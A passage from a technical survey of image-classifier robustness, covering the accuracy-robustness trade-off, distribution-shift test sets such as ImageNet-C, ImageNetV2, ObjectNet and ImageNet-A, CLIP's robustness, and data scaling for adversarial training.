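Other critics questioned whether altering the inputs in the artificial problem should count as an attack. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz and colleagues (2018) require an adversarial example to keep its true label, judged by the data distribution. Reversing the weak features breaks this rule. With 10,000 weak features and the values above, a typical altered input with x₁ = +1 is over three million times more likely to come from class −1 than from class +1. An accurate classifier should therefore change its answer, and the supposed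 trade-off disappears. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

Tianyu Pang and colleagues developed a related idea in 2022. The usual robust error compares the network's output for an altered image with the label of the original, which rewards the network for giving the same answer after any permitted change. Suppose 90% of people would call a half-hidden sign a stop sign, and 70% would do so after a permitted change. A network that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 matches those proportions, but the usual robust error penalises the difference between its two answers.

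Pang and colleagues instead compare a network's output for each altered image with the true probabilities for that image. Under this definition, a network that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere is the best possible on both clean and altered images, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images, so the training method can only approximate this goal. The resulting networks ranked high on RobustBench but still had lower clean accuracy than standard networks.

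Both objections depend on how the true label is defined. If it is the label people would give, a change of 8/255 rarely alters it for a clear photograph, and the old and new definitions of error nearly coincide. If it depends on statistical patterns in the data, the definitions can differ greatly, because a change that people barely notice may reverse thousands of weak but genuine clues. Someone worried about a tampered road sign cares what people see, so redefining the error does little to reduce that risk.

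### Existence or learning

The proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Tsipras and colleagues describe data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that a classifier with both properties exists and show how training can fail to find it. The disagreement is over which assumption fits photographs, a question that no theorem settles.

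If robust models lose accuracy because they are hard to learn, more images and better training should keep shrinking the loss, but if part of the loss is inherent, it should level off above zero. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) favours the first explanation, concluding that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise, for which the amount of training data is very important. Robust models in *VanillaBench* still average 3.5 to 17.5 points less clean accuracy than standard networks of similar design, but both explanations allow for a gap at present amounts of data.

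People classify ordinary photographs well, and a change of 8/255 hardly affects what they see, so a classifier that is both robust and about as accurate as a person must be possible. Today's robust networks are far less accurate than people when attacked, so most of their shortfall is a failure of learning. Human performance does not show that a robust classifier could match the most accurate standard networks, which score 99.5% on CIFAR-10. If robustness necessarily reduces accuracy on photographs, the loss is probably in the last few percentage points, where networks may be using patterns that people cannot see.

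## Natural images unlike the training set (2018–2026)

Standard test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so they give little idea of how well a classifier works on images from other sources. From 2018 onwards, researchers built new test sets to measure the effect of this change in source, known as distribution shift. The best-known ones reuse ImageNet's classes, so anyone can test an existing ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it.

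### Fifteen artificial corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs distorted by software in 15 ways. Three of the distortions add noise, four add blur, and four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The other four change the contrast, stretch the picture, enlarge its pixels or compress it as a JPEG. Each distortion is applied at five strengths, which makes 75 versions of every photograph.

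Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. For corruption c, the Corruption Error is

CE = (sum of the network's error rates on c at strengths 1 to 5) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The sums are 250 and 350, so the network's Corruption Error for fog is 250/350, or 71%. The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions.

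A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all pictures. A second measure, the relative mCE, therefore subtracts the error rate on clean pictures from each error rate on corrupted ones before adding them up. If the clean error rates in the example are 24% for the newer network and 43.5% for AlexNet, the sums become 130 and 132.5, a ratio of 98%. The newer network makes far fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog reduces its accuracy by almost as much.

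| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The error rate on clean images fell by almost half from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the accuracy lost to corruption grew slightly. The later and larger designs did better on both measures.

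Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, since the test is meant to measure how well a network handles distortions it was not trained on. Earlier work had found that training on one type of blur does not make a network robust to other types.

### Collecting the same test set twice

Researchers can specify how artificial fog changes an image, but they don't know in advance how two real collections of photographs will differ. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested a broad range of networks on new images, which the researchers gathered by following CIFAR-10's original procedure as closely as they could. The networks lost between 4 and 10 percentage points of accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the experiment for ImageNet. The researchers took pictures from the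 same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid crowd workers the original labelling instructions. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

| Network | Original test images | New test images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Newer networks gained about 1.11 points on the new images for every point they gained on the original set, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. This suggests that years of tuning had not fitted the networks to the original test images. If it had, newer networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

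Recht and colleagues traced the drop to how people had picked the images. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate pictures and selected those that showed, say, a banana. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The researchers built three correctly labeled test sets from the same candidates, each using a different rule for selection frequency.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
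|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as accuracy varied among all the networks that came after AlexNet. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued that even the matched set was harder than intended. Only a small group of workers had judged each picture, so some difficult pictures got a high count by luck and entered the set as easy ones. They estimated the true drop at less than 3.6 points. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on small decisions in collecting the test images, even when every label is right.

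### Chairs on their sides

People tend to photograph things from familiar angles and in familiar places, so a network can learn to rely on both. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) removed these cues in *ObjectNet*. They asked crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 object rotations, and drew a box on the camera screen for the worker to line the object up with.

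The 5,982 workers took 95,824 pictures, of which the researchers kept 50,000. Many workers photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object, and the researchers discarded these photos, partly because networks recognized them very easily. The final set has 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, although most of the objects are centered and barely obscured.

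Part of that drop comes from the surroundings. *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022) reports that accuracy rises by 20–30% when the network receives only the object, cut out of the scene. The original figure therefore overstates the effect of unusual rotation, but the drop still matters in practice because a classifier in use seldom receives objects already cut out.

### Pictures chosen because a model failed

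ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), contains 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. The "A" stands for adversarial, although the photographs were selected rather than perturbed. The researchers downloaded a large number of labelled pictures and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a common network, on ten crops of each. They deleted a picture if either version recognised any crop or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often each type of confusion could appear and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures and had 8,925 after the networks' filter, 1,452 after the limit on confusions, and 80 in the final set.

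A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, and the researchers estimated their own accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The networks mistook thin radiating lines for harvestmen, which are long-legged arachnids, and associated snow with shovels. In successive frames of one video, they labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

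The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures because the networks recognised them or came close, and the test uses a selection of the remaining 11%. Any network similar to the one used as a filter must therefore score near zero, so ResNet-50's 2.17% is not an estimate of how often it recognises unusual pictures.

Selecting images that one model misclassifies also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 pictures, including 60 that both get wrong. If we build a test from A's 100 mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. If we use B's mistakes instead, the scores swap.

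A test built from one model's mistakes is very hard for models of that generation but can become much easier for the next. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect for ImageNet-A, which was built from ResNet-50's mistakes. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to random guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. On the other natural test sets, accuracy dropped less at first, but later networks recovered the loss slowly.

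### Accuracy on the line

ImageNetV2 had shown that a network's accuracy on the original images almost determines its accuracy on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this is with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on ordinary test images, and for many pairs of test sets the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training set.

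Very different kinds of models fell on the same line, including methods much older than deep learning. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not above it.

The lines are straightest when both axes use Φ⁻¹, the function that converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that produces such a line. Give every network a skill s and every image a difficulty, and let the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the network classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy on the whole set is

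Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy gives a linear function of s. This holds for every test set, so the transformed accuracies on any two sets also lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. With σ = 1 in both sets and mean difficulties of 0 and 0.5, a network of skill 1 scores 76% and 64%, and one of skill 2 scores 92% and 86%. The more skilled network loses less accuracy, as in the experiments. Recht and colleagues offered this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

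Ordinary accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy under every shift. In one test, Miller and colleagues ran networks trained to detect breast cancer on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training images and used different staining and imaging methods. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can reverse it, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the best model on a public test will be the best on its own images.

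### Effective robustness

If more accurate networks automatically do better on shifted images, a higher score on those images does not prove that a training method made the network more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a network lies above the line. They write β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard network with ordinary accuracy x. The effective robustness of a network f is

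ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f).

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' fit gives β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, in percentage points. A network that scores 76% on ImageNet should score 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2% on the new images. If it scores 67%, its effective robustness is 2.8 points. A second network that scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on the new images does better on both tests, but its effective robustness is zero because the fit predicts 68.6%.

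A method can also raise effective robustness while making the network worse. Suppose a special training method lowers a standard network's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 66%. The line then predicts 53.1% accuracy on the new images, and the network scores 57%, so its effective robustness is 3.9 points. But before the special training, it got about 64% of the new images right. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on the new images, here about −7 points, relative robustness, and a useful method has to improve both relative and effective robustness.

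### What moved models off the line

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet networks, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or distorted training images. Almost none of these features helped on re-collected and re-photographed test sets like ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Success on artificial tests did not predict success on natural ones either. Across the non-standard networks, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on image corruptions was 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05.

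Training on much more data was the only approach that raised networks above the line on several natural test sets, and it did not always work. On ImageNetV2 and similar sets, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. A network trained on a Google collection of 300 million pictures was 0.23 points below the line. In the best case, extra data cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

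The number of images alone did not seem to move networks off the line. When the researchers trained networks on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the line. They suspected that the variety or quality of the labels might matter, but training on only 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes did not move networks off the line either. These training sets were all smaller than ImageNet, so the experiments could have missed an effect that appears only in larger collections.

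### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), was much further above the line than any of these networks. It learns from web pictures and their captions. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training makes their outputs similar when a caption belongs to a picture and dissimilar when it does not. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and chooses the closest. It can therefore label ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

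Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven test sets of natural images unlike ImageNet's by up to 75%. CLIP differed from earlier networks in the content and number of its training images, its use of captions and its loss function, so any of these could have been responsible.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues tested possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately. They built ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text, so that they could train on captions without changing the source of the pictures. Captions, the loss function and the size of the training set could not account for CLIP's robustness, but switching from ImageNet pictures to YFCC, a broader collection of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially.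 They concluded that the choice of training images explains most of CLIP's advantage and that captions help mainly by making large collections easy to assemble. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) revisited the question and, as its title indicates, gives captions more credit.

If the data are responsible, the word "robustness" may be misleading. A network trained only on ImageNet has seen few drawings, but the web is full of them, so a test made of sketches may not be a shift for CLIP at all. CLIP also lacks the advantage that training on ImageNet gives a network on ImageNet's own test images, which may explain part of its distance above the line. The practical benefit for someone deploying a classifier is real either way, but it may not extend to pictures that are also rare on the web.

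### Does adversarial training help with natural images?

One might hope that adversarially trained networks also cope better with unusual photographs. The results depend on the kind of shift.

| Test | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 images | A PGD-trained network lies almost exactly on the line |
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy of a ResNet-50 falls from 2.17% to 1.68% |
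| Neighbouring video frames | Effective robustness +6.7 points on average, relative robustness −8.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | For the best such network, effective robustness +22.7 points, relative robustness +5.7 |

In the video test, a network is right only if it labels every frame in a group of similar frames correctly. Undefended networks got more groups right than adversarially trained ones, because adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy so much. Adversarial training may still have helped with the differences between frames, which are small, much like those between an image and its adversarial version. ImageNet-R is the only natural test in the table where adversarial training clearly helped. This may be because adversarially trained networks rely less on faint patterns, and paintings lack many of the fine textures of photographs.

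*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), by Dong Yin and colleagues, helps explain the mixed results. Any picture is a sum of waves of brightness. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail and grain. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high-frequency changes, which improves accuracy on images with fine-grained noise. But it lowers accuracy in fog and at altered contrast, which mostly change the low frequencies. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that adversarial training reduces robustness to low-frequency changes, and *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises evidence that adversarially trained networks are sensitive to low-frequency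 noise.

Yin and colleagues tried to improve performance in fog by training the network with random low-frequency noise that had the same mix of frequencies as the fog corruption. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency noise but did worse in fog. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, because low frequencies hold most of the information in a photograph.

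Adversarial examples can still be useful as extra training material. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), the aim was higher accuracy on ordinary pictures. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using their average and spread over a batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different averages and spreads, so mixing them gives the layers statistics that fit neither. The method, AdvProp, gives each kind of image its own normalisation layers and shares all the other weights:

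1. Compute adversarial images from a batch, using the layers reserved for them.
2. Calculate the loss on the clean images with the ordinary layers, and on the adversarial images with the reserved ones.
3. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.
4. After training, discard the reserved layers and classify with the ordinary ones.

AdvProp improved EfficientNet-B7's results by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C and 7.0 on ImageNet-A. Larger networks benefited more. The method requires considerably more computation for training, as *Fast AdvProp* (2022) notes, and is not designed to withstand attacks. Its results show that ordinary adversarial training reduces clean accuracy partly because of how the network processes clean and adversarial images. Someone mainly concerned about fog or odd angles has little reason to choose standard adversarial training, but may benefit from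 a method like AdvProp.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older test sets. *ODP-Bench* (2025) includes ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet among its 29 datasets, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) evaluates CLIP on most of the same ones.

The strongest models have little room left to improve on some of these test sets. By 2022 CoCa, a Google model trained on pictures and text, had reached about 90% on ImageNet-A and 96% on ImageNet-R without training specifically for either. Its ImageNet-A score equals estimated human accuracy, so that set can no longer separate the best models well. CoCa scored a little over 80% on both ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, which left more room for improvement, though ambiguous pictures may keep any model from reaching 100%.

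The larger problem is that the older test sets were all designed to differ from ImageNet, while current models train on pictures from the whole web, as *LAION-C* (2025) points out. *LAION-C* replaces ImageNet-C's corruptions with artificial distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to these models.

Other new tests change how the images are made or chosen. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an image generator to increase a disturbance gradually and find the point at which a classifier starts to fail. When human viewers checked the generated images, only about 1% did not belong to their intended class. *OODBench* (2026), a test for vision-language models, automatically sorts existing images into familiar and unfamiliar ones, so it can easily be extended to new sources.

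Training on the web also makes it more likely that a model was trained on the test images. ObjectNet's images were published in 2019 with a one-pixel red border so that such copies could be detected. Testers remove the border before running a model, and anyone with access to a training set can search it for images that still have the border. Few companies publish their training sets, so outsiders usually cannot check a commercial model this way.

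## More data, larger models and the cost that remains (2018–2026)

Robust networks may lose accuracy either because no better classifier exists or because training fails to find one. If training is the cause, more images should help. Since 2018, researchers have tested this by adding training images, at first hundreds of thousands and later hundreds of millions.

### Why robustness can need more examples

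Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) began *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* by noting that a network trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 classified its training images almost perfectly, even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% with one.

To see how this can happen, they studied an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d features. Feature i comes from a bell curve with mean y·θᵢ and standard deviation σ, where the θᵢ are unknown numbers of typical size 1 and σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). The attacker can change every feature by up to ε, which is at most 1/4. Leaving aside constant factors, a learner needs

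- one labelled example for 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs;
- at most ε²·√d examples for 99% accuracy under attack, unless ε is so small that one is enough;
- at least ε²·√d / log d examples to do noticeably better than guessing under attack.

The last bound holds for every learning method. An accurate and robust classifier exists here, unlike in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, but the number of examples needed to find it grows roughly as √d.

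Suppose there are 10,000 features, every θᵢ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The learner multiplies its single example by the label and uses the result as weights. Each weight is the true value plus noise about five times as large. On an unaltered input the noise mostly cancels, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 40,700, nearly all of it from noise, so the attack removes about 10,200 from an average score of 10,000. The classifier then does no better than a coin toss. With the correct weights, the same attack would remove only 2,500.

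Averaging more examples reduces the noise. With 100 million features and σ = 50, one example is still enough to classify unaltered inputs, but this learner needs just over 100 to do better than guessing when inputs are attacked.

The gap depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. A change of 0.25 cannot alter the sign of such a feature, so rounding each feature to +1 or −1 removes the attack, and the classifier again needs only one example. MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white, which helps explain why networks became robust on MNIST long before they did on photographs. Rounding does not help with photographs, because many of their pixel values lie close to a rounding threshold.

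### Half a million unlabelled photographs

Labelling images is expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that most of the extra images need no human labels. A robust classifier has to give the same answer for an image and every slightly altered version of it, and a developer can train for that without knowing the right answer. They proved that in Schmidt and colleagues' artificial problem, a learner with enough unlabelled examples needs only as many labels for robust learning as for ordinary learning.

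For CIFAR-10 they used robust self-training, the remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues later analysed for linear regression. They trained a standard network on the 50,000 labelled images, used it to label 500,000 more, and then trained a new network on all 550,000 with the TRADES loss.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10's creators had used as their source. Most of its images don't belong to CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the researchers trained a classifier to select those that probably did. They also excluded any image close to one in the test set.

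The extra images raised accuracy under the strongest gradient attack tested from 55.4% for plain TRADES to 62.5%, and raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. They raised a standard network's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%. The clean-accuracy gap between standard and robust training therefore shrank from about 11 points to under 7, as one would expect if only robust training had been short of examples.

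Extra training images improved robustness almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, 531,000 extra images raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0% without their labels and to 86.4% with them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently used unlabelled Tiny Images to improve robustness on CIFAR-10.

But the returns diminished, with the first 100,000 unlabelled images giving about half the benefit of all 500,000. Many tasks have no suitable collection of extra photographs.

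### Images from a generator

An image generator can produce as many pictures as a developer wants. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) added a million pictures from a diffusion model to CIFAR-10's 50,000, which raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points. Training on the generated pictures alone worked better than training on the original 50,000 alone, though adding 500,000 extra real photographs helped more than adding the generated pictures.

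Later that year, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reported 66.10%, a gain of 8.96 points over the best earlier network that used no outside photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model that makes more realistic pictures and reached 70.69%, which also beat every earlier network that had used outside photographs. According to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), about 30% of the images in each round of Wang and colleagues' training were real and 70% were generated.

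| Work | Extra training images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, as tested by Carmon and colleagues | none | 55.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 62.5% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | generated | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | generated | 70.69% |

The first two figures come from tuned PGD attacks and the others from AutoAttack. AutoAttack usually finds more errors, so the later gains are, if anything, larger than they look.

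These generators had learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images, so they could not supply information missing from the training set, which is what Schmidt and colleagues' theorem concerns. The gains suggest that adversarial training had left much of the information in those images unused. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* found that even random, unrealistic images improved robustness a little, which fits this reading. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) gets a further improvement by training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations, in addition to using its pictures.

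### A scaling law and its ceiling

Would still more images and larger networks finish the job? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

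N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. E is the part that neither a larger network nor more data can remove. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The researchers measured realism with the FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and would be zero for a perfect generator.

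The fit suggested that developers with good generated images should enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate, and that the previous record network was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total compute, beat that 267-million-weight network by about one percentage point. With more compute and 500 million training samples, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

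The long-range prediction is less encouraging. Even with a perfect generator and a training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the formula gives a loss of 0.53, of which 0.48 is E. Bartoldson and colleagues converted these losses into accuracies and found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Their best network took somewhat over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes today's network designs and training methods, and the history of generated images shows that a change of method can make a large difference.

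### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A ceiling below 100% would be explained if some attacked images no longer showed what their label says. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a commercial vision-language model, classified the altered versions, and the humans rated their own confidence as high or low. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They found 727 images invalid.

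In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had turned a picture labelled "horse" into something that looked like another animal. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

This weakens the usual justification for the 8/255 budget, which is that a change of this size doesn't affect the correct label. In 32-by-32-pixel images, it sometimes changes the label. The problem is probably worse for robust networks, since they rely more on shapes that people also see, and an attack has to alter those shapes to succeed. Earlier research had also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on standard ones.

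The raters averaged 90.46% on the whole test set, assuming they would have correctly classified every image that the network did. This is very close to the predicted ceiling, but the match should be treated with caution because there were only three raters, all from the research team and with a stake in the result. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and an attack designed for a particular person might have fooled that person more often.

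Invalid images also explain little of the gap between networks and people. The network trails the raters by 16.8 points on all the images, and by 17.0 points (79.49% to 96.46%) when the invalid ones are removed.

### Combining a standard and a robust network

A developer who cannot accept the loss of accuracy on clean images can run a standard network and a robust one on each image and mix their probabilities. It is hard to choose how much weight to give each network, because under attack the standard one often gives a wrong answer a probability close to 1, which outweighs the robust network's output.

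MixedNUTS, which Yatong Bai and colleagues published in 2024, combines a robust network with a standard one. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS exaggerates this difference so that the robust network determines the output when its confidence is high, and the standard network determines it otherwise.

In the invented example below, both pictures show a stop sign. Each cell gives the probabilities of "stop" and "speed limit", in that order, and the small remainder belongs to "give way". We sharpen the robust network's output by raising its probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them to add up to 1. The mix weights the standard network at 48% and the sharpened robust network at 52%.

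| Picture | Standard | Robust | Robust, sharpened | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.50 | 0.14, 0.85 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Attacked | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.998, 0.002 | 0.52, 0.48 |

The mix is right both times, although each network is wrong once. Without sharpening, the mix would give the attacked picture 0.37 for "stop" and 0.58 for "speed limit". MixedNUTS uses a more flexible adjustment with three tunable numbers and does not retrain either network. Bai and colleagues reported that it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points.

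A hybrid improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it does not make its robust network any stronger. It still fails if an attacker can make that network confidently wrong. It also has to run two networks for each prediction.

### Where the leaderboard stands

*VanillaBench*, a survey from July 2026, compares 186 robust models on RobustBench with standard networks. The third column below shows how far, on average, the robust models trail standard networks of the same or similar design in clean accuracy.

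| Test | Models | Average gap (points) | Average clean accuracy, ten most robust | Most robust model, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 93.65% | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 93.80% | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 74.87% | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 77.94% | 78.80% / 62.12% |

The best standard ImageNet model scores 91.0%, and the ten most robust models trail it by 13 points on average. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *VanillaBench* reports that MixedNUTS comes closest to the best standard model, trailing it by 4.27 points.

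The four most robust models all use MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Sajjad Amini and colleagues. It suppresses small variations in an adversarially trained network's internal values around their averages. The 75.28% model's accuracy fell to 73.10% when testers tried a different attack, so its lead over Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% is doubtful. Suppressing small variations may also weaken the gradients that most of AutoAttack's components follow.

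*VanillaBench* found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models. Research on adversarial training has continued.

The survey is a single-author preprint, and some of its figures should be treated with caution. For 94 of the 184 matched models, nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact design, so the author used that of a related design. With exact matches only, the average gaps run from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Some substitutes are much smaller networks, which probably explains why the most robust ℓ2 model appears to beat its standard counterpart. Some captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, while the tables give an average of 87.49%.

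The CIFAR-10 results nonetheless suggest that much of the lost accuracy comes from poor learning. The PGD-trained network of 2017 scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues improved on these scores by 6 and 28 percentage points. The two would not have risen together if robustness could only grow by reducing accuracy. The gap is much wider on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class, as expected if a shortage of examples is the main limit. But these results don't rule out a small unavoidable loss of accuracy, and even the best robust model misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

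### The images a network calls "cat"

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed looking for the remaining weakness in images far from any photograph. They considered the set of all possible images to which a network assigns, for example, a "cat" probability above 0.9, and asked how many independent directions it extends in. Many images in this set look like noise to a person.

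To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the "cat" probability passed 0.9. They repeated this many times and measured how the resulting pictures varied. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the main directions of variation. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 3,072 if the variation is equal in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because the first direction has most of the variance.

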